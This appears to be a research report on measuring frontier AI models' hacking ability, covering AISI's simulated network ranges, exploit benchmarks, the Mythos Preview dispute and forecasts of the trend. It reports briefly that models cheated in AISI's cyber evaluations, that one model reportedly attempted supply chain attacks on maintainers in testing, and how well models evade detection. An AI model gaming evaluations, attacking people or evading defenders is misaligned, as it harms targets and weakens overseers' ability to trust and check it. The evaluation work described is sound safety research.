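| The Last Ones | Small company network | Planted | No defenders or defensive tools | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer checkpoint 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
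| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Planted | No defenders or defensive tools | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint 3 of 10; GPT-5.5 none |
| Zero Energy | Company doing commercial research | None planted | Stronger controls and automated protection, but no defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The newer Astra model also needed less time and money to finish. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168, while the medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra or 23 with GPT-6 Astra. If a criminal group had access to the model without its safeguards, the cost of running it would hardly limit how often the group could try.

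GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which news reports often cited, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A useful comparison would be with the time human experts need to break into the same network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage instead compared the run with the five months AISI had spent building the range.

AISI was especially struck that both Astra models had, in its words, carried out "original and experimental security research". It said they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. It matters because a model that can do research might find a new way into a network even after a careful organisation has closed off the well-known ones.

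### How much of the result was due to better models

In a blog post that KBY Technologies quotes, the NCSC called the outcome "a significant step up in cyber capability", and the comparison between the three models supports that description. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of all three. Several other features of the test made the attack easier than it would have been on a real network, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

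The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, but a model with a 78% chance per run would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap but doesn't fully explain it. If Zero Energy took 32 equally reliable steps and GPT-5.6 Sol really had a 5% chance of finishing, Sol would be about 91% reliable at each step. A model that finishes 78% of the time would be about 99.2% reliable at each step, which is a failure rate more than 90% lower.

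The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may not be due only to one generation's progress. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so Astra may have done better partly because it is a more expensive model. AISI also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The institute has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not rank OpenAI against Anthropic or Google.

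Progress since the spring is harder to measure. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much, so comparing the two does not give a doubling time.

The test conditions matter more for predicting how the models would do on a real network. The most important was a setup mistake that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The models had no login details, but AISI said that they effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore shows much more about moving through a network than about getting into it. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

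The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attack also began with access to the network. The result is still relevant to risk, because attackers often get a first foothold by simple means and many organisations rely on internal barriers to contain them. The Astra models got through Zero Energy's internal barriers in every completed run.

Zero Energy was also missing some protections. AISI turned off one group of Windows security features because it worked poorly inside the simulation, and the computers lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network without cloud services is unusual today. These simplifications gave an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search through.

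The lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI said that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It therefore described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although a skilled person working with a model may be a more realistic threat than a model working alone.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

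The Zero Energy result was also an outside check on OpenAI's own assessment. A model can meet the company's "Critical" threshold through zero-day exploits or a novel attack carried out from start to finish, in both cases against hardened targets. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" level. While OpenAI was still testing Astra, it said it could not rule out "Critical" for that model.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. It said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and build exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance, which matched the zero-day criterion. On 17 November OpenAI gave the same rating to both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol.

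AISI said that its results, which concerned the other criterion, supported the rating. The Astra models received only a high-level goal, and they devised and carried out a complete attack on a network that AISI considered hardened. Agreement from a government institute is valuable because companies have commercial reasons to rate their own models too high or too low.

Irregular reached a more limited conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, and that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two conclusions are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, which had some Windows protections turned off and an accidental opening.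 OpenAI's definition of "Critical" does not specify how strong a target's defences must be to count as hardened, so people will inevitably disagree about some borderline cases.

The "Critical" rating describes what a model can do, and OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for models that receive it. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cybersecurity help than the version AISI tested. It offers a more permissive version to approved security users through a programme called Daybreak, and monitors their use. Selling a "Critical" model to the public therefore does not give every customer "Critical" hacking ability unless the safeguards fail.

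### Networks with active defenders

No one tried to stop the attack on any of AISI's three ranges. Zero Energy's protective software worked automatically, but no security team watched for alarms, and no person or AI responded to them. On the earlier ranges, models faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alert. A completed run therefore doesn't show whether defenders would have caught the model first. It also doesn't show that the model is bad at hiding, since the model had no reason to try.

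The little evidence available suggests that frontier models are relatively weak at evading detection. In Irregular's tests, this was GPT-6 Astra's weak point and had hardly improved since GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy did not test this ability.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges that includes some defences, supports the same conclusion. The frontier systems it tested in the first half of 2026 completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks and got past some protective software. But their results varied greatly from run to run, and they struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in and left warning signs when under pressure from defences. Zero Energy has probably made the findings on long chains and consistency out of date, because the Astra models completed a long attack every time. It gives no similar reason to discard the finding on warning signs.

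RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. It also describes how clean test networks could understate the danger. In its experiments, one AI model built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An AI attacker might therefore do better than its test scores suggest on a real network where defenders had only partly cleaned up an earlier break-in.

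Realistic defences are hard to add to a simulated network. Large organisations often use endpoint detection and response, software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack and can respond to them. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) explains that leading commercial products now contain AI components that make their own decisions, differ between vendors and work in ways the customer cannot see. A model that beats one product, or a simple substitute built for a test, may therefore fail against another product.

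Until such tests exist, the Zero Energy result applies most directly to organisations with sound security settings and nobody watching the alarms. A large bank with a round-the-clock security team has a further chance to stop the intruder, and the size of that advantage depends partly on the attacker's speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders have a 5% chance of discovering and removing an intruder in each hour of an attack. The chance that the intruder survives T hours is then

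0.95^T.

An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape removal about 11% of the time. That rises to 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours and 76% at the fastest run's 5.3 hours. On this assumption, a faster model would succeed far more often against the same defenders even if it were no better at hiding. The gain would be smaller if the faster model set off just as many alarms and an automatic system responded to them at once, and larger if each alarm had to wait for a person to investigate.

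## Tests on real software, and the dispute over how large the jump was

AISI's ranges are networks built for testing. Banks and utilities mostly run browsers, databases and operating systems that other organisations wrote and have spent years repairing, so their risk also depends on whether models can break that software. Some tests use flaws that developers have already fixed, and newer ones use current products with no planted flaws. Results from both kinds of test contributed to a dispute over whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability or clever marketing.

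### Past flaws in real programs

*CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Causing a crash is much easier than building a working attack, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can exploit flaws. The test also no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw.

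*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get beyond crashing a program. It used 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, with V8's usual defences switched on. The score counts 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through partial control of its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each capability, using random values where a model might otherwise cheat by repeating an old answer.

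The models also received the patch for each flaw, as attackers do once a company releases it, so ExploitBench is directly relevant to the exposure window. The tasks are hard even with the patch. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such flaw in its deployed software.

Eight publicly available models routinely triggered crashes, but none of them managed to run its own code in the main test. GPT-5.5 came closest, on one flaw, and succeeded on that flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws. Such an exploit would not take over a victim's computer by itself, because an attacker would also have to break the browser's outer barrier around V8.

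*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Its 898 past flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Each task starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, and the model has two hours and one attempt to turn it into an exploit. The exploit must retrieve a hidden string that only unauthorised code could reach. An AI judge then checks that the model used the given flaw rather than an easier way in.

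With the standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 about 21%.

The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Most of the exploits stopped working, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21.

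| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitGym, break-in by any flaw, defences off | 226 | 210 |
| ExploitGym, break-in by the given flaw, defences off | 157 | 120 |
| ExploitGym, break-in by the given flaw, defences on | 45 | 21 |
| ExploitBench, running its own code, defences on | 18 | 0, or 1 with OpenAI's software |

The size of Mythos Preview's lead therefore depends heavily on what one counts. It was 8% ahead at breaking in by any means, but had more than twice as many successes with the defences on. Defended software is the better guide to risk, since most users leave these protections enabled. On the Linux kernel, however, GPT-5.5 did better, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12 without defences and eight to three with them.

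Mythos Preview had some advantages in this comparison. It received extra instructions, Anthropic helped run its tests, and an Anthropic model was the only judge of its exploits. When the researchers compared that judge with human experts on 58 exploits, it made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. At that rate, the judge would have wrongly credited Mythos Preview with about five successes, far too few to explain its lead of 37.

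Two hours was also too short to find Mythos Preview's limit. With six hours per task, it was still adding exploits at the end, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

Working exploits cost far less to produce than Google's $10,000 reward. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $260 per working exploit when failures are included, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4. These figures come from tests with the software's defences and the model's safeguards turned off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how the filters would hold up against someone trying to get around them.

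### Combining the tests into one index

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Averaging the scores would not have worked, because no model had taken every test and scoring 50% on an easy test shows less skill than scoring 20% on a hard one.

An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, both on the same scale, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores at once. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method, which UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) outlines. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which amounts to

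odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1) when its ability is 400 points higher.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. If a third model scores 91% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, the hard test is 400 points harder, so model B is 400 points better than model A.

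Epoch AI fitted a straight trend line to its index results since early 2025 and checked when that line would reach each model's score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove a large gap between the two models. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from a few tests, namely ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had exploited. Anthropic built the smart-contract test and reported that Mythos Preview exploited every contract. A single number also hides differences between kinds of target, such as GPT-5.5's better results on the Linux kernel. But ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which outside researchers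 designed, support the same conclusion as the index when defences are on.

Epoch AI also explains why many people thought the two models were about equal. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks people cited were nearly saturated.

### Whether Mythos was overstated

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Most of the dispute was about the claim of discovery, which the benchmarks above leave largely untested because they mostly measure exploitation.

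Anthropic's supporters could point to reports from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to secure their own software. Epoch AI collected several of these reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found any new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, or authorised attempts to break in, in under three weeks. Its statement also covered OpenAI's models, so it is weaker evidence about Mythos. The partners had received free use of the model, so they were not neutral, but they knew their own code better than any outside tester.

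The sceptics' favourite example was curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of its roughly 178,000 lines of code in May. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg, the project's lead developer, called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

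Epoch AI took this to mean that earlier AI systems had already found the flaws in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but many other flaws remained. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* reports that AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, and other organisations later found 18 more. One had been in the code since the early 2000s, so the May scan must have missed it. AISLE found six of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic's models found one. In October curl's developers prepared fixes for another 22, including one of high severity, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

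The later discoveries rule out the explanation of the May result most favorable to Mythos Preview, that curl had almost no flaws left to find. They don't show that other models are better, because many people searched for months, while Mythos Preview had made a single scan. Curl is also unusual because its developers had already used several AI scanners on it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on a bank's own software that nobody has examined this way.

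AISLE also supplied the sceptics' other main argument. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models recognised a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Both flaws already had patches.

These tests left out much of the work of finding flaws, because a model that searches a whole program must first work out where to look and must also recognise sound code. Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Five of them reported a flaw at least once, and three did so every time. If one piece of code in 1,000 were flawed, and a model flagged that piece and half of the others, its user would have to sort through about 500 false alarms to find the one real flaw.

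Fort replies that a good system around the model can do this sorting, and that the system matters more than the model. A small experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument. The researchers put a tiny model inside a pipeline with automatic crash detection, prepared attack inputs and hand-written rules for spotting suspicious code. The pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model triggered none of them, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The pipeline was responsible for nearly all of the success, but the flaws were planted and experts had made the tools. The paper also describes a larger and more impressive project, which used an open-weight model and an automatically improved set of supporting software to find ten zero-days in a production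 web browser, all confirmed by the vendor.

*"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later article by Fort, claims that AISLE's system matches Mythos at finding zero-days while using widely available models. AISLE has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, as Anthropic had in the opposite one. The curl results give the claim some support. If true, it shows only that expert-built systems can make up for a weaker model. An attacker without that expertise would still gain from a model that needs less help. There is less disagreement about exploitation, because Fort did not have the models build or run exploits and accepted that Mythos appeared to be ahead there.

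Spending also makes the partners' reports hard to interpret. Recorded vulnerabilities surged at the same time as Project Glasswing, which came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Some of the surge may have come from the money, since an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of a better model, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same budget and the same unexamined code.

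In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark that tested whether models could discover flaws. The closest alternative was a private Anthropic benchmark in which models had to find flaws on their own and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. This roughly doubles the odds of success, a much smaller gain than on ExploitBench. A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E*, tests whether models can find, trigger and repair flaws.

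ExploitGym gives some incidental evidence of how well models find flaws. Models sometimes broke in through a flaw other than the one they had been given, usually because they had found a more useful one nearby. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 tasks and Mythos Preview in 69. Some of these may have been known flaws that the models remembered, and a model that can exploit the given flaw has less need to look for another. Still, these results don't suggest that Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding flaws.

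Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but was less certain about its advance in discovering flaws. In discovery, the model probably raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately. This fits the evidence from the spring well and means that both camps were partly right, since Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills and Stenberg had tested only discovery.

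### Current products and later models

Tests on old flaws can't fully show whether a model can find flaws on its own, because its training data may have described them. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, databases, online services and other systems, with their normal defences in place where possible. The testers plant no flaws and don't tell the model where to look. They set a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model succeeds only if it recovers a hidden value that it could get only by reaching the goal.

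Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether it is possible, so Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how complex the system is, how strong its protections are and how closely experts have already examined it. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Because companies keep patching their products, Irregular compares models only on the same software versions and at the same time.

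Irregular, working with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, its set of simulated multi-stage attacks, and separate exercises on evading detection.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
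| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The predicted difficulties don't match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the overall scores are more trustworthy than the scores by difficulty. Both models failed every Elite challenge, which suggests that they still can't hack some well-protected products, but the other percentages imply that the Elite group had no more than about 30 challenges.

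GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Irregular is reporting them to the affected companies and has withheld the details. Some of the 86 successes used known flaws, because FrontierCyber also includes old versions of some products, and Irregular did not publish separate totals for these. In at least one case the testers had also switched off an outer protection, so the exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary user.

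OpenAI's involvement calls for some caution, though AISI's Zero Energy test also found a large gap between the same two models. Extra spending probably doesn't explain the improvement, because at equal per-token prices, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This kind of evidence was missing in the spring, and it suggests that newer models have become better at finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

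Irregular's comparison covered only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show how large Mythos Preview's advance in discovery was. CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison between companies, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores were comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 37%. GPT-6 Astra, about five months after Mythos Preview, scored 59%, about twice Mythos Preview's score. But the benchmark tests whole attacks, so its scores don't measure discovery separately.

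Later results have largely settled the argument about exploitation. By July 2026, the strongest models that UK AISI and CAISI compared exploited an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run their own code, slightly more than Mythos Preview did in the original paper. For the near-term risk to banks and utilities, this matters more than the unsettled question about finding flaws, because attackers often use flaws that already have a patch.

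curl provided another test of vulnerability discovery in November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all low severity. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Stenberg did not know which model the service used, and curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

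The scan gives mixed support to Epoch AI's view of where the newer models are better. About nine in ten of the reports identified something that needed fixing, so few were false alarms in that sense. But the service was poor at distinguishing security risks from ordinary bugs, and 80% of its reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. By then Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for 2026, and every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

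## Why the trend is hard to extend into the future

A forecast of when models will reach a given level of hacking skill depends on their current level, how fast they are improving and whether that pace will last. All three are uncertain. AISI calls the exponential curve it fits to its results an imperfect model, and warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

### Which way the errors run

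Most of the known measurement problems make models look less capable than they are. One is saturation, since a test can't measure progress beyond its maximum score. In June 2026, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's V8 component, as unsaturated. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). The top score on ExploitBench can't rise any further, however much later models improve. METR (2026) adds that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful once models get very good.

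Token limits also lower scores and make progress look slower. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time the task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. AISI's simple supporting software lowers scores further, though its effect on the slope is less clear.

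Published scores can also lag behind the abilities of the models companies already have. The scores are too low when testers receive an early checkpoint, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, and they leave out models that companies use internally before release. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes heavy internal use for coding and generating data while only selected customers had access. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra, then unreleased, might receive a "Critical" rating.

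Outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals or leaks it, so public scores can be a fair guide to the present threat even when they are a poor guide to the next six months. Government testers see models slightly earlier. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI released it on 17 November.

Small samples can make an estimate too high or too low. If AISI's six longest tasks suit AI unusually well, its longest horizon estimates are too high. Each trend line is also based on few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, a difference that shifts the predicted date by more than five months over six doublings.

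Jumps between model generations make the choice of dates matter even more. Anthropic tracks its models' general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, reports that growth on this index became 1.86 times as fast if the recent period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. Both figures use the same final data point.

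Some errors make models look more capable than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown, although finding such shortcuts is also useful in hacking.

Tests built on old material can also overstate a model's skill. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. The recent flaws may have been harder, but the model may also have learned about the older ones in training, which would have inflated its original score.

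AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A rising average therefore doesn't guarantee progress on the particular skills needed to attack a payment system or a power plant.

On balance, the measurements probably underestimate what models can do. The token limit alone changes the measured horizon about sevenfold, and there is no comparable evidence that cheating or familiar material inflates it by nearly as much.

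### A worked extrapolation

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests. A 20-hour task is 75 times as long, and

log2 75 ≈ 6.2 doublings.

At 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach 20 hours after about 29 months, in early 2028. At eight months per doubling, they would reach it after about 50 months, in late 2029.

About eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. This result isn't directly comparable with Sonnet 4.5's, because the two differ in success rate, token budget and kind of task. Comparing them anyway would give 6.2 doublings in eight months, or one every 1.3 months.

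Six successes in ten attempts is a lower standard than an 80% success rate. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as in the earlier example of a time horizon, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on 20-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 7.5-hour tasks. Using 7.5 hours instead of 20 removes 1.4 of the 6.2 doublings.

Sonnet 4.5 also had a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview had up to 100 million. AISI found that a budget of 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and that older models gained less. If a larger budget would have tripled Sonnet 4.5's horizon, adjusting for it removes another 1.6 doublings. The larger budget also makes the trend steeper. The table applies these changes one after another.

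| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doublings needed | Months, if doubling takes 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens | Months, if it takes 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% success, 2.5 million tokens | 6.2 | 29 | 50 |
| 60% success | 4.8 | 23 | 39 |
| Larger budget triples the starting horizon | 3.2 | 15 | 26 |
| Larger budget makes the trend 60% steeper | 3.2 | 9 | 16 |

The nine months in the last row are close to the actual eight. This match is weak evidence, because the tripling is a guess and the calculation was done after the outcome was known. But it does show that the test conditions could explain most of the surprise, without any sudden change in the speed of progress.

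Differences in the kind of task are harder to correct for. The Last Ones consists of 32 steps that would take an expert less than 40 minutes each on average, on a weakly defended network with a planted attack route. That makes it easier than a single problem requiring 20 hours of thought, but harder than 32 separate puzzles, because one failed step can ruin the whole attack.

A fairer comparison uses the same kind of task, token budget and success rate. On AISI's narrow tasks, at 80% success and with 2.5 million tokens, the horizon rose from 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 to about two hours for the best models of mid-2026. That is 2.9 doublings in seven months if the later figure is dated by the release of the spring models, or in nine months if it is dated by AISI's publication, so the doubling time would be between 2.4 and 3.1 months. Two rough data points are a weak basis for a trend, and AISI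 changed its fitting method between them. Still, growth over this period was probably faster than the 4.7-month estimate and much slower than one doubling every 1.3 months.

Even if the 16-minute figure was measured perfectly, a bank would have been wrong to conclude from it in autumn 2025 that 20-hour attacks were years away. The figure is for 80% reliability, which attackers don't need. Under the same assumed link between task length and success, Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of more than four hours. If its attempts were independent, five tries at such a task would give a 67% chance of at least one success. An estimate for defenders should therefore use the budget available to an attacker and the lowest success rate that would make an attack worth trying.

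### How earlier forecasts turned out

AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months, then one of 4.7 months. The spring 2026 models exceeded both trends, although the first estimate was longer partly because its trend line started earlier.

Peters's June 2025 estimate of a five-month doubling time held up better, but it started from a 50% horizon of six minutes, while AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour. A tenfold difference in the starting level equals 3.3 doublings, or about 16 months at AISI's later rate, so two forecasters who agree on the speed of progress could still disagree by that much about when a capability will arrive.

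Anthropic also overestimated how long its competitors would take to catch up. When it announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, Axios reported. About three weeks later, AISI found that GPT-5.5 came close on The Last Ones. That result overstates the forecast's error, because AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the version that Anthropic's partners received was well ahead at exploiting defended software. GPT-6 Astra met a stricter standard by clearly surpassing Mythos Preview about five months after the announcement. Even by that standard, Anthropic's shortest estimate was slightly too long and its longest was more than a year too long.

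AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had also expected Zero Energy to hold for longer, but he gave no date, so the size of his error is unknown. The accidental opening in the range's outer defences may have shortened the time it held. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for software tasks also soon looked too low.

All of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but they are weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem. A handful of models from two companies caused nearly all the surprises. The sample is also skewed toward failed forecasts, because a test range that stays difficult for as long as its designers hoped does not get news coverage.

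Forecasts that overestimated progress are harder to find. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if the time horizon for software tasks doubled every month after Mythos Preview. The horizon would grow from an estimated 87 hours to more than five years of expert work by the end of 2026. The article called this unlikely, so it isn't a failed forecast, but it shows how quickly extrapolating from one jump can produce extreme results. Hacking ability did not rise that fast at first. Monthly doubling would have quadrupled the horizon in the two months between Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, but Epoch AI found the newer model only modestly better on cyber benchmarks.

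Forecasts of harm have a different record from forecasts of capability. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters gave a final estimate of 4% that such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. No such attack took place, even though the bar for disruption was fairly low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough.

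One question is a very small sample, and the 4% dates from just before the deadline, when little time was left for an attack. An attack would also have gone uncounted if nobody had publicly linked it to both AI and a state. But the result illustrates that capability can rise much faster than expected for half a year without producing the harm people fear.

### A new trend or a one-off jump

The spring 2026 models may have started a faster trend, or they may be a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate. The forecasts from these two possibilities diverge over time. A one-time jump of seven months, Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview, brings every later milestone forward by seven months. If the doubling time halves instead, a milestone that was two years away arrives one year early, and one that was four years away arrives two years early.

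The best argument that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump comes from the models that followed it. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and that model's score on the company's general index was back on the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, and suggests that Anthropic may have trained a larger model than usual, which would give a temporary boost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored slightly below Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated attacks.

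The jump also looks smaller when other companies' models are included. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all companies. This analysis deserves limited weight because Naam reportedly used an AI model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and at least one converted score appears to be wrong. Naam's analysis and Anthropic's index also measure general ability, but on Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was well above the trend for all companies.

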